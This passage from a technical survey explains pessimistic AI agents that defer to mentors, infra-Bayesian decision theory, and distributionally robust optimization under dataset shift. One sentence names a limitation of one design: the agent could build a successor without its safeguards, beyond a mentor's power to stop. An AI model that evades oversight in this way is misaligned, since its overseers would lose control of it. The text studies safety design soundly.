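Let μ be the true environment and E an event. The list of world-models also contains a variant, μ_E, which matches μ exactly until E happens and then gives the maximum loss forever. No observation made before E can tell the two apart, so the variant's weight stays in a fixed ratio to that of the true model. As long as the agent keeps the variant, any action that causes E has the maximum worst-case loss. The agent therefore does something else or, if nothing else is better, hands over to the mentor. The theorem gives the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time:

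$$\Pr(\text{agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model, and c_E is the prior weight of the variant divided by w(μ), so the denominator is the prior weight of the variant. If that weight is 3%, the guaranteed probability is zero at a β of 0.97 and one third at 0.98, and reaching 90% requires a β of 0.997. Events that take longer to describe usually get much smaller weights, so β has to be much closer to 1. Designers therefore need some idea of how complicated the catastrophe could be, although they don't have to describe it.

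The theorem assumes that the true environment is on the list, that the list contains the variant for every event of concern, and that a program can recognize the event within a fixed computing budget. It also doesn't rule out the mentor causing the event.

The four models in the running example fail the second condition because each holds q constant forever. Suppose the designer instead gives the last 3% to a model in which q is 0.05 until a new group of users arrives and 0.5 afterwards. Data from the existing users can never lower this model's weight relative to the first one's. As the other two models lose weight, its share rises to about 4%. An agent with a β of 0.98 therefore keeps the model, automates cases from the existing users, and switches to full review when the new ones arrive. This protection comes from the model of change the designer included, not from the data.

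Raising β keeps more of these disaster models in the set. The agent then avoids more new actions, including useful ones, and relies on the mentor more. Even so, Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They give no rate for either result, so the agent may need help for a very long time. They also cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

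The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a loss of 0 and one with a loss of 0.5. For any β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people in more complex settings too, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99% certain. That argument is informal. The agent also requires far too much computation to run except with very simple models.

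### Pessimism without a set

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from a single prior. They object that the 2020 agent is complicated and has no convergence rates, and that its safety bound weakens as the environment becomes more complex. Their agent minimizes ordinary expected loss. True losses run from 0 to 1, but the agent's prior also allows a very large loss, M, which never occurs. When the agent's predicted average loss reaches 2, a mentor takes over.

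A probability of 2/M for permanent disaster, or 0.2% if M is 1,000, is enough to trigger this. In familiar conditions, experience lowers the probability of disaster below that threshold. But just after a simple event happens for the first time, the prior still gives substantial weight to models in which everything goes wrong from that moment, so the predicted loss jumps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if M is at least roughly 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit of K doubles the M required, and the bound on how often the agent needs rescuing rises in proportion to M.

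Mentors also take over at random to show the agent better strategies, with a probability that falls from 1 in 10 at step 1,000 to 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. With this help, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows slightly faster than the two-thirds power of the total number of steps.

The design has other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly, and it treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may never perform better than its mentors can. It could also build a successor without the same safeguards, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

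Both designs need a capable mentor, who may be expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. Any algorithm that acts in the first round whatever the input can have infinite expected regret. Plaut's algorithm acts to learn only when an input is close enough to familiar ones that a mistake cannot be catastrophic.

### When the true environment is not on the list

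Cohen and Hutter make their key assumption safe by letting the list include every environment a computer could simulate, which also makes the agent impractical. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism framework drops the assumption. Kosoy argued on the podcast AXRP that an agent's hypotheses have to be simpler than the agent, while the real world contains the agent and may contain more complex agents. If so, no hypothesis the agent can use will describe the world exactly.

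Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) shows how this can mislead a Bayesian. A sequence runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, but the agent assumes that it comes from a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. However much data the agent has seen, at the end of each long run it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, and that side then does not appear at all in the next run.

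One of Gelb's readers objected that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to simulate it. For example, two functions of a network may both be too hard to compute in general, but a single well-chosen test case can tell them apart. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no list of hypotheses broad enough to be useful and simple enough to learn from will contain an exact description of the universe.

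In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions. The agent specifies a set by stating a property of the world and including every distribution that has it. In a sequence of bits, for example, "every even bit is zero" is a hypothesis that leaves the odd bits completely open, even if no computer could predict them. A Bayesian cannot do this, because averaging over possibilities for the odd bits always produces some definite prediction about them. The agent has prior weights w over its hypotheses C₁, C₂ and so on, and it chooses the policy that minimizes

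$$\sum_i w_i\,\max_{P\in C_i}E_P[\text{loss}]$$

Suppose the designer of the running example gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that q lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that it lies between 0.05 and 0.5. Automation scores 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.85, partial review scores 1.54, and full review scores 2, so the agent chooses partial review. If it had used a single worst case over both sets, it would have chosen full review.

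### Updating without changing the plan

Updating each distribution in a set separately can make an agent abandon its own plan. In the earlier example with two urns, the agent accepts a bet that pays $100 if the known urn's ball is black and costs $40 if it is red, then refuses the bet after learning whether the two balls match.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by keeping two extra pieces of information for each distribution: the probability it gave to what the agent has observed, and the expected loss in the branches that did not occur. After an observation L, the score of a policy is

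$$\max_{P\in C}\Big(P(L)\,E_P[\text{loss}\mid L]+b_P\Big)$$

where b_P is the probability-weighted loss from the other branches. A rescaling step follows, which does not affect the ranking.

Let p be the share of black balls in the unknown urn, with gains counted as negative losses. Suppose the agent planned to accept the bet after either answer, and then learns that the balls match. The branch where they do not match still contributes −50 + 70p. Accepting now adds 20 − 70p, so the total loss is −30 for any p. Refusing adds nothing and leaves the total at −50 + 70p, which is 20 in the worst case, so the agent accepts as planned.

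If the agent had instead planned to refuse when the balls did not match, b_P would be zero. Accepting would have a worst-case loss of 20 and refusing a loss of 0, so the agent would refuse. The right update therefore depends on what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. Infra-Bayesianism gives up one of Siniscalchi's three properties, the requirement that choices depend only on what is still possible.

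### Learning and irreversible mistakes

This framework does not keep an agent out of traps, meaning actions whose harm it can never undo. Guarantees about learning usually assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, and Kosoy told AXRP that dealing with irreversible ones is a separate question. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids traps, but only if its list of hypotheses includes the truth. Infra-Bayesianism does not need this, but its agents can learn only if exploration is not fatal. Both approaches minimize a worst-case loss, so a combined theory may be possible.

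Some learning results for infra-Bayesian agents concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and sees the result. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds for agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. In one special case, total regret over N rounds grows roughly with the square root of N, so average regret shrinks towards zero. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains that this unusual form of regret requires the agent to learn the true set and then match the best loss it could guarantee against that set's worst member. This is easier than matching the best choice in hindsight.

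Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on a bandit problem with two options. One option paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the 70% option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to its world being risky.

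| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution reduced its performance as much as choosing the worse option 99 times would have. The test covers only small problems without lasting states, so it shows the trade-off clearly but provides little evidence about larger systems.

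### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics of infra-Bayesianism point out that the worst case can be arbitrarily unlikely, so someone who planned for it might plan for a fatal stroke in the next few seconds. The framework's developers reply that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and a hypothesis can assign strokes a low probability. Hopeless hypotheses also have little effect on the choice. In the running example, a hypothesis under which every arrangement loses 10 adds the same amount to each score, so the ranking doesn't change. If full review reduced that loss to 9, a hypothesis with a weight of 5% would shift the comparison by only 0.05.

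This reply works only for possibilities that have weights. Aryal and colleagues describe another bandit, in which one option gives a reward between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%, and the odds may change at every step. Their agent always picks the second option, even if the first keeps giving rewards more often, because an adversary could be setting a trap. If the agent also had a hypothesis in which the odds were stable, it could learn to exploit the first option. So the designer still decides how pessimistic the agent is by choosing which uncertainties get probabilities.

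Another objection is that nothing requires the agent to plan for the worst case within a set. The developers answer that doing so provides a guarantee, and that planning for the best case provides no comparable one. If the agent can learn its hypotheses and the true environment satisfies one of them, then in the long run its expected loss is no higher than the level it can guarantee under that hypothesis.

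### Uncertainty about the loss itself

The same mathematics applies when the designer doubts the loss function instead of the world. An infrafunction scores each way of choosing by its worst-case loss over a set of candidate loss functions. Suppose the designer has estimated the losses and trusts the estimates to within ε on average, where the average is over the options that people usually choose. If ν(x) is how often people choose option x and μ(x) is how often the agent does, the agent's worst-case loss is

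$$E_\mu[\text{estimated loss}]+\varepsilon\,\max_x\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}$$

The second term penalizes the agent for choosing any option much more often than people do, because a large error in an option people rarely choose barely affects the average.

Suppose managers of similar systems choose full automation 10% of the time, partial review 60% and full review 30%, and the estimated losses are 0.5, 1 and 2. If ε is below 0.05, the agent should always automate. If ε is above 0.75, it should copy the managers exactly. In between, it should drop full review and keep the managers' ratio of automation to partial review, automating one time in seven and using partial review otherwise. This method, called quantilization, is one of the few cases in which an agent strictly prefers to choose at random. With an ε of 0.2, the mixture has a worst-case loss of 1.21, compared with 1.33 for partial review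 alone and 2.5 for automation alone.

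## Choosing the shape of the set

A computer can apply the worst-case rule only if the designer describes the set in a form the computer can search. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) offers several standard forms, which differ in the shifts they allow and the worst-case distributions they produce.

### Moment sets

A moment set contains every distribution whose averages meet stated conditions:

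$$\mathcal U=\{P : E_P[f(Z)]\in F\}$$

Here f lists quantities such as a case's value and its square, and F gives their permitted averages. Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of stock ordering, which many researchers regard as the first work on DRO, specified only the mean and variance of demand.

Suppose a review team receives an average of 50 unfamiliar cases a day and cannot cope with 80. If the designer knows only the mean, Markov's inequality limits the share of days with 80 or more cases to 50/80, or 62.5%. A two-value distribution reaches this limit, with 80 cases on 62.5% of days and none on the rest. If the designer also knows that the standard deviation is 10, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the count differs from the mean by 30 or more on at most one day in nine. The worst case for that bound has three values, with 50 cases on eight days in nine and either 20 or 80 on the ninth.

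Real workloads rarely jump between two or three values, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that moment sets always include distributions that do, even when there is enough data to rule them out. A moment set allows distributions of almost any shape, including those with values that never appeared in training. If it fixes the mean, though, it excludes any rise in the average workload, which may be what the designer fears most. Designers can avoid this by giving the mean a range instead of a single value.

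### Divergence balls

A divergence ball limits how much the probability of each case can change relative to its nominal probability:

$$D_\phi(P,\hat P)=\sum_z \hat P(z)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)}\right)\le r$$

The function φ is zero when the ratio is 1 and penalizes departures from 1. Choosing φ(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the KL divergence, and φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

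For a chi-squared ball, the worst-case distribution has a simple formula, provided that the radius is small enough to keep every probability positive:

$$P^*(z)=\hat P(z)\left[1+\sqrt{\frac rV}\,\big(\text{loss}(z)-m\big)\right],\qquad E_{P^*}[\text{loss}]=m+\sqrt{rV}$$

where m and V are the mean and variance of the loss under the nominal distribution. Cases with above-average losses become more likely, in proportion to the excess. Under the KL divergence, the worst case multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for small radii all smooth divergences behave alike: the worst case adds a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. A designer who uses one of them is therefore choosing to avoid decisions whose losses vary widely.

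Like the KL ball, the chi-squared ball can't include a case that the nominal distribution rules out, but two related sets can. One uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Its worst-case distribution moves probability from the case with the lowest loss to the case with the highest, which may be new, although most studies add a condition that forbids new cases. The other set swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence. A distribution in a ball of radius r can then give up to 1 − e^(−r) of the probability to new cases, or about 4.9% when r is 0.05, however different those cases are from the training data.

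### Wasserstein balls

The worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein ball shifts probability to where the loss rises most per unit of distance, because this adds the most loss within the radius. Gotoh and colleagues show that for a small radius r, the extra loss is about r times the steepest such rise from any case in the data.

The running example shows the difference between reweighting and moving once it includes a third kind of case, absent from the training data. Full automation loses 0 on familiar cases, 10 on unfamiliar ones and 30 on the third kind. The three kinds lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and every ball in the table has a radius of 0.1.

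| Set | Familiar | Unfamiliar | New | Automation's worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution only | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Chi-squared ball | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% | 1.19 |
| KL ball | 82.7% | 17.3% | 0% | 1.73 |
| Wasserstein ball | 92.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 2.25 |
| Total variation ball, new cases allowed | 85% | 5% | 10% | 3.50 |

The worst-case distribution in the chi-squared and KL balls only makes unfamiliar cases more common, so its loss cannot exceed 10, however large the radius. In the Wasserstein ball, the worst-case distribution turns all the unfamiliar cases into new ones, because this adds 20 to the loss per unit of distance. The rest of the radius goes to turning some familiar cases into new ones, which adds 15 per unit.

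This result depends on where the designer places the new cases. If they were at 20 on the line instead of 2, they would be too far away for the worst case to use them. The worst case would instead make 15% of cases unfamiliar, giving a loss of 1.5. A Wasserstein ball can therefore contain new cases without its worst case using any of them.

### Mixtures of known groups

Designers who can divide the data into groups, such as regions or types of user, can build a set from the groups themselves:

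$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_g w_g P_g : w\in\mathcal W\Big\}$$

where P_g is the distribution of cases in group g, w_g is the group's share of deployment, and 𝒲 contains the permitted combinations of shares. The set allows the mix of groups to change but excludes new groups and changes within a group.

Expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so if any mix is possible, the worst case consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. If 𝒲 caps each group's share, the worst case assigns the largest allowed share to the group with the highest loss, then to the group with the next highest. In the running example, the limit Q on the share of unfamiliar cases defines a set of this kind with two groups. Designers can also draw a divergence ball around the group shares instead of around the whole distribution. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study that did this with a chi-squared ball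 for a demand distribution with several peaks.

A group mixture is easy to explain and check, because its worst case is a mix of populations that the designer has already measured. Its protection depends on how the designer draws the groups. A system that fails on older patients in rural clinics may look adequate if the designer groups patients by age and by clinic separately, but never by the two combined.

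### Letting only part of the distribution change

A joint distribution over inputs X and outcomes Y has two factors:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

In an input shift, often called covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The system receives a different mix of cases, but the chance of each outcome for a given case is unchanged. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also shift, so inputs that look the same lead to different outcomes than before. Both kinds of shift occur in practice, and they require different sets.

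The KL divergence separates the two exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)=\mathrm{KL}(P_X,\hat P_X)+E_{P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{Y\mid X},\hat P_{Y\mid X})\big]$$

With a ball around the joint distribution, the radius can be divided between the two terms in whatever way makes the loss largest. Suppose automation gets half of unfamiliar cases wrong and loses 20 on each error, for an average loss of 10 on those cases. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case raises the share of unfamiliar cases from 5% to 14% and the error rate on them from 50% to 84%, for an average loss of 2.42 across all cases. If the designer has good reason to think the error rate is stable, they can set the second term to zero, and the same radius then gives a worst-case loss of 1.73.

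Some changes affect both factors. Doctors order a blood test more often when they suspect a disease, so a diagnostic model can learn to treat the order as evidence. If a hospital starts testing everyone, the inputs change, and so does the chance that a patient with a test order is ill.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, handle such cases by dividing the variables into three groups:

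$$P(V,W,Z)=P(V\mid W,Z)\;P(W\mid Z)\;P(Z)$$

The variables in Z keep their distribution, the distribution of those in W given Z may change, and those in V depend on the others as before. The user also chooses a fraction of the data, such as 40%. The method then finds the 40% with the highest average loss, while keeping the distribution of Z the same as in the full data. This is equivalent to letting the probability of any case rise by a factor of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5.

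The researchers applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They fixed patients' demographics and disease status and let decisions about ordering tests vary. The model's own hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. The ordering rate in the worst-case data reached 23% at a fraction of 39%, where the estimated accuracy roughly matched the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital.

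The comparison covers only one pair of hospitals in the same network. The researchers also needed the second hospital's ordering rate to pick the fraction, so the result supports the shape of the set but not a way of choosing its size. Like the KL ball, the method can only reweight the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that records from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department.

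### Sets with a few interpretable parameters

Designers can also state the possible changes directly. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, define a set by a short list of numbers δ, with δ = 0 giving the training distribution. In their simulated example of laboratory testing, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. The parameters change the log-odds of a test:

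$$\log\frac{P_\delta(\text{test}\mid Y)}{1-P_\delta(\text{test}\mid Y)}=\begin{cases}-1+\delta_0 & \text{healthy}\\ \phantom{-}1+\delta_1 & \text{sick}\end{cases}$$

If both parameters must stay between −1 and 1, the testing rate lies between 12% and 50% for healthy patients and between 50% and 88% for sick ones. A doctor can judge whether these ranges are realistic, but would find it hard to judge a KL radius. The set excludes every change outside the formula, such as a less accurate test. Its worst case is a complete distribution that the designer can describe in a sentence, for example "the hospital tests half of all patients, whether or not they are ill".

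The direction of a change can matter as well as its size. When Thams and colleagues changed the testing rate for all patients together, a small increase slightly improved the model's performance, and a decrease did more harm than an increase.

They also tested a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated photographs of faces. The set had 31 parameters, which controlled how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick occurred in each group. The method uses only the training data to estimate a quadratic approximation to the loss, then finds the worst parameters within a fixed distance of zero. Under those parameters, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one typical run, the worst shift was more damaging than all 400 random shifts of the same size. It raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, which suggests that the classifier relied on baldness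 to predict gender.

The approach did not cover changes in how a face with given attributes looks. Thams and colleagues caution that the worst-case loss can create false confidence if the parameters leave out an important real change.

Someone therefore has to decide which changes to include. *Which Directions Matter?* (Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies a related choice for errors in a problem's numerical parameters instead of its probability distribution. A designer has a long list of possible directions of error and can cover only a few. Adding the most useful direction at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible average coverage, and no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP. The method gives no protection against directions missing from the original list.

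Some distance balls also reduce to a few parameters. For bell-shaped distributions of one variable, a version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances has the form

$$W_2^2=(\mu-\hat\mu)^2+(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A radius of 5 then allows the mean to move by 3 and the standard deviation by 4. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) uses the version for several variables, partly because people can interpret changes in means and covariances more easily than a distance between whole distributions.

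### Worst cases that no mechanism would produce

Critics of broad sets object that the worst case can combine changes that would never happen together. If nothing limits the parameters in the testing example, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues show that the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues gives the same worst case whenever the chosen fraction is below 27%. Doctors test 27% of healthy patients and leave 27% of sick ones untested, so a subset with less than 27% of all patients can consist entirely of these two groups.

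If the worst case in the set is implausible, the guarantee still holds, but the loss limit may be much higher than necessary. A designer might then reject a useful model because of its loss at a hospital that could not exist.

Causal knowledge can exclude such cases. In the testing example, a change in hospital policy affects who gets a test but not how old the patients are. If the designer treats testing as dependent on disease alone, when it also depends on age, the set can include distributions in which a new testing policy changes the ages of the population. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw a similar effect with a real diagnostic model. The worst-case input shift changed the age distribution substantially, but the worst-case change in test ordering did not change it.

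Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, apply the same idea to Wasserstein balls. They compare four sets, each inside the one before:

1. The ordinary ball moves probability without any causal restriction.
2. The next respects the order in which causes precede effects.
3. The third respects the causal graph, which records which variables directly affect which.
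4. The last also keeps the equations that link causes to effects, so that only the unexplained variation in each variable can change.

If one variable barely affects another in the training data, the third set still includes distributions in which the effect is strong, but the fourth does not. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) derives the worst-case distribution for another causal set in this family. Its formula averages exponential weights over the training cases, so that distribution can spread probability around them instead of concentrating it on a few points.

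These restrictions protect the designer only if the causal model is right. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, an assumption that often fails in medicine. Fixing the equations can also rule out real changes. A hospital that rewrites its testing policy changes the equation for test orders, which Thams and colleagues allow to vary. The designer therefore has to know both the causal graph and which of its links could change.

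Less detailed knowledge can help too. *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) describes a heart-disease study that includes too many older men. The study's designers know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. The method finds the distribution with an average age in this range that is closest to the training data in KL divergence. It then draws a divergence ball around that distribution and discards any distribution in the ball whose average age is outside the range. This moves the centre of the set towards the deployment distribution, so the radius does not have to cover a known difference.

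### Robust under one set, fragile under another

Two reasonable sets can lead to opposite changes to the same decision. Gotoh and colleagues simulate a shop that buys a product for 2 per unit, sells it for 10, and pays a penalty of 4 for each unit of demand it can't meet. Unsold stock is worthless. The data are 100 simulated demand levels, most from a distribution with a mean of 10 and the rest from one with a mean of 100.

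| Set | Radius | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution only | 0 | 24 |
| Chi-squared ball | 1.7 | 44 |
| "Budgeted" set | 0.45 | 18 |

The chi-squared ball puts extra weight on the rare days of very high demand, when the shop pays large penalties, so the shop orders more. A budgeted set instead caps the factor by which any probability can rise, here at 1.45, so its worst-case loss is the average loss over the worst 69% of outcomes. Most of those are low-demand days with unsold stock, so the shop orders less.

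Ordering 18 makes the losses on high-demand days even larger, so measured by the chi-squared ball, this "robust" order is less robust than the ordinary order of 24. Ordering 44 lowers the shop's sensitivity to small chi-squared shifts only from 211 to 186, and it cuts expected profit from 13.2 to 3.3.

A Wasserstein ball would leave the order at 24 over a wide range of radii. For any order between the lowest and highest demand in the data, the fastest way to increase the loss is to reduce demand on a day when the shop already has stock left over. This adds 10 to the loss for each unit of demand removed, whatever the order. The worst case therefore adds the same amount to the loss of every such order and doesn't change their ranking.

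Gotoh and colleagues recommend first examining the losses of the ordinary solution, then choosing a set that targets its weakness. In this example, rare large losses suggest using the chi-squared ball. Because this method looks for the weakness under the nominal distribution, it can miss a danger that does not appear in the data.

A designer who sets a radius has to state the exact formula for the distance, because its name can refer to more than one formula. The chi-squared divergence that Gotoh and colleagues use, for example, is half the one that Kuhn and colleagues define. In the running example, which has only familiar and unfamiliar cases, a radius of 0.1 covers shares of unfamiliar cases up to 11.9% under Kuhn and colleagues' definition, and the worst-case rule selects full automation. Under Gotoh and colleagues' definition, it covers shares up to 14.7%, and the rule selects partial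 review.

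## Choosing the radius from data

Designers can size an uncertainty set statistically, by making it large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, called its coverage. The true distribution here is the one that produced the training data, which may differ from the one in deployment. If a ball around the data has 95% coverage, then with 95% probability it contains the true distribution, and in that case no decision's true expected loss can exceed its worst-case expected loss over the ball. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds for every decision and every loss function at once.

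Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn derived such a guarantee for Wasserstein balls in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015). Their radius comes from a theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin on how quickly a sample approaches the distribution behind it. For large samples it is

$$r_n=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(2,d)}$$

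where d is the number of dimensions in the data, n is the sample size, and η is the accepted probability of missing the true distribution. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on how often extreme values occur, which must be rarely enough for the theorem to apply. A smaller η enlarges the radius only slightly, but the exponent makes the radius shrink very slowly when d is large.

### Why the coverage radius shrinks slowly

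The exponent follows from how much probability a sample of n points puts in the wrong place. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a d-dimensional unit cube, split into M equal cells. Each cell's share of the sample typically differs from 1/M by about √(1/(Mn)), so the misplaced probability over all M cells is about √(M/n).

Now correct the sample in stages, from coarse cells to fine ones. Halving the sides k times gives 2^(dk) cells of width 2^(−k). Correcting the errors at that stage means moving about √(2^(dk)/n) of the probability over a distance of about 2^(−k), so the total work is roughly

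$$\sum_{k}2^{-k}\sqrt{\frac{2^{dk}}{n}}\;=\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_k 2^{k(d/2-1)}$$

The sum stops when there are about as many cells as observations. The cells are then n^(−1/d) wide, and any remaining correction moves probability no further than that. In one dimension the terms get smaller as k rises, so the total is of order n^(−1/2). In two dimensions the terms are equal, so the total is of order n^(−1/2) times a logarithmic factor. In more than two dimensions the terms get larger, so the total is of the same order as the last term, n^(−1/d).

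No way of moving the probability avoids this, because n points leave gaps in a high-dimensional space. Balls of radius s around the observations cover a volume of at most a constant times n·s^d. If s is a small enough multiple of n^(−1/d), most of the cube lies further than s from every observation, so most of the probability has to move at least that far. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) accordingly describes the rate as essentially optimal.

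The table shows n^(−1/max(2,d)), leaving out the constants and the logarithm.

| | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 observations | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 observations | 0.0032 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 1 billion observations | 0.00003 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Data needed to halve the radius | 4 times as much | 1,024 times as much | About 10³⁰ times as much |

The constants are a problem even in one dimension. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a certified radius for a stricter Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any probability mass can move. The formula divides by the lowest value of the true density, which designers rarely know, so in practice they tune the radius and lose the guarantee.

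### Guarantees that need a smaller radius

A loss guarantee is valid whenever the ball contains the true distribution, but it can also be valid when the ball doesn't. In the running example, full review has a loss of 2 on every case, so a radius of zero gives a correct limit on its loss, even though a ball of that size almost never contains the true distribution.

The difference can be large for less trivial decisions. Suppose cases fall into 1,000 equally common types and the designer has 100,000 observations. By the usual large-sample approximation, a chi-squared ball needs a radius of about 0.0107 to contain the true distribution with 95% probability, because the estimated shares of all 1,000 types can be wrong. A guarantee for one fixed decision only has to allow for the error in its average loss. The worst case in a ball of radius r adds √(rV) to that average, where V is the variance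 of the loss, and the usual 95% upper limit on an average of n observations adds 1.645√(V/n). The two are equal when r is about 0.000027. The radius of 0.0107 is about 400 times as large and adds about 20 times as much to the average loss.

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, proves that the loss guarantee holds whenever the ball contains the true distribution. A radius that achieves 95% coverage therefore makes the guarantee hold at least 95% of the time, and the smallest radius needed for the guarantee cannot exceed the smallest needed for coverage. The two can be far apart. Across 4,000 portfolio problems in one of Guo's simulations, balls with a radius of about 0.03 never contained the true distribution, according to an approximate measure of distance, but the promised loss limit held every time. The smaller radius is valid only for a particular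 loss and set of decisions, so a designer who changes either must recalculate it.

Several results use this gap to reduce the radius to order n^(−1/2). The simplest concern linear prediction, where the loss depends on each case only through a weighted sum of its features, so the relevant distributions are one-dimensional however many features there are. Jose Blanchet and colleagues instead look for the smallest ball likely to contain at least one distribution, not necessarily the true one, under which the truly best decision would be optimal. Their radius is also of order n^(−1/2), but the result applies only in the limit of very large samples with a fixed number of dimensions.

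Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extends the rate to finite samples and general loss functions. With a radius of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, the following holds with high probability for all decisions at once:

$$E_{\text{true}}[\text{loss}]\;\le\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U_r}E_P[\text{loss}]+\varepsilon_n$$

where ε_n shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The proof rests on two approximations. For a small radius, the worst case adds about r times V′ to the average training loss, where V′ measures how steeply the loss changes from one case to a nearby one. Under Gao's conditions, the sampling error in a decision's average loss is at most of order V′/√n. A radius proportional to 1/√n therefore covers that error in any number of dimensions. To move from one decision to all of them, Gao also has to limit how varied their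 losses can be. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) obtains finite-sample results without the transport inequalities on which Gao's proof relies.

Kuhn and colleagues describe how the radius's effect also changes at the rate n^(−1/2). If the radius shrinks faster than this, its effect becomes negligible compared with the sampling error, and the method behaves like ordinary training. If it shrinks at exactly this rate, it acts as a moderate penalty on sensitive decisions. If it shrinks more slowly, the penalty outweighs the sampling error, and the shape of the set largely determines the result.

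### Cross-validation

Most practitioners choose the radius by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, train with each candidate radius on all but one part, and measure the loss on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, they keep the radius with the lowest average loss.

In *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026) illustrate why. They learn the step sizes of algorithms that solve optimization problems, and prove that a large enough radius gives a valid loss guarantee. But their certified radius shrinks only like n^(−1/q), where q grows with the square of the number of steps. For a basic algorithm that takes ten steps, q is 89. They therefore use cross-validation to choose the radius for their experiments.

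Cross-validation estimates how well a radius performs on new data from the same source. It doesn't guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution or that the worst-case loss is a valid limit. For any fixed radius, the calculated limit still applies to every distribution inside the ball, but the designer no longer knows the probability that the ball contains the true distribution.

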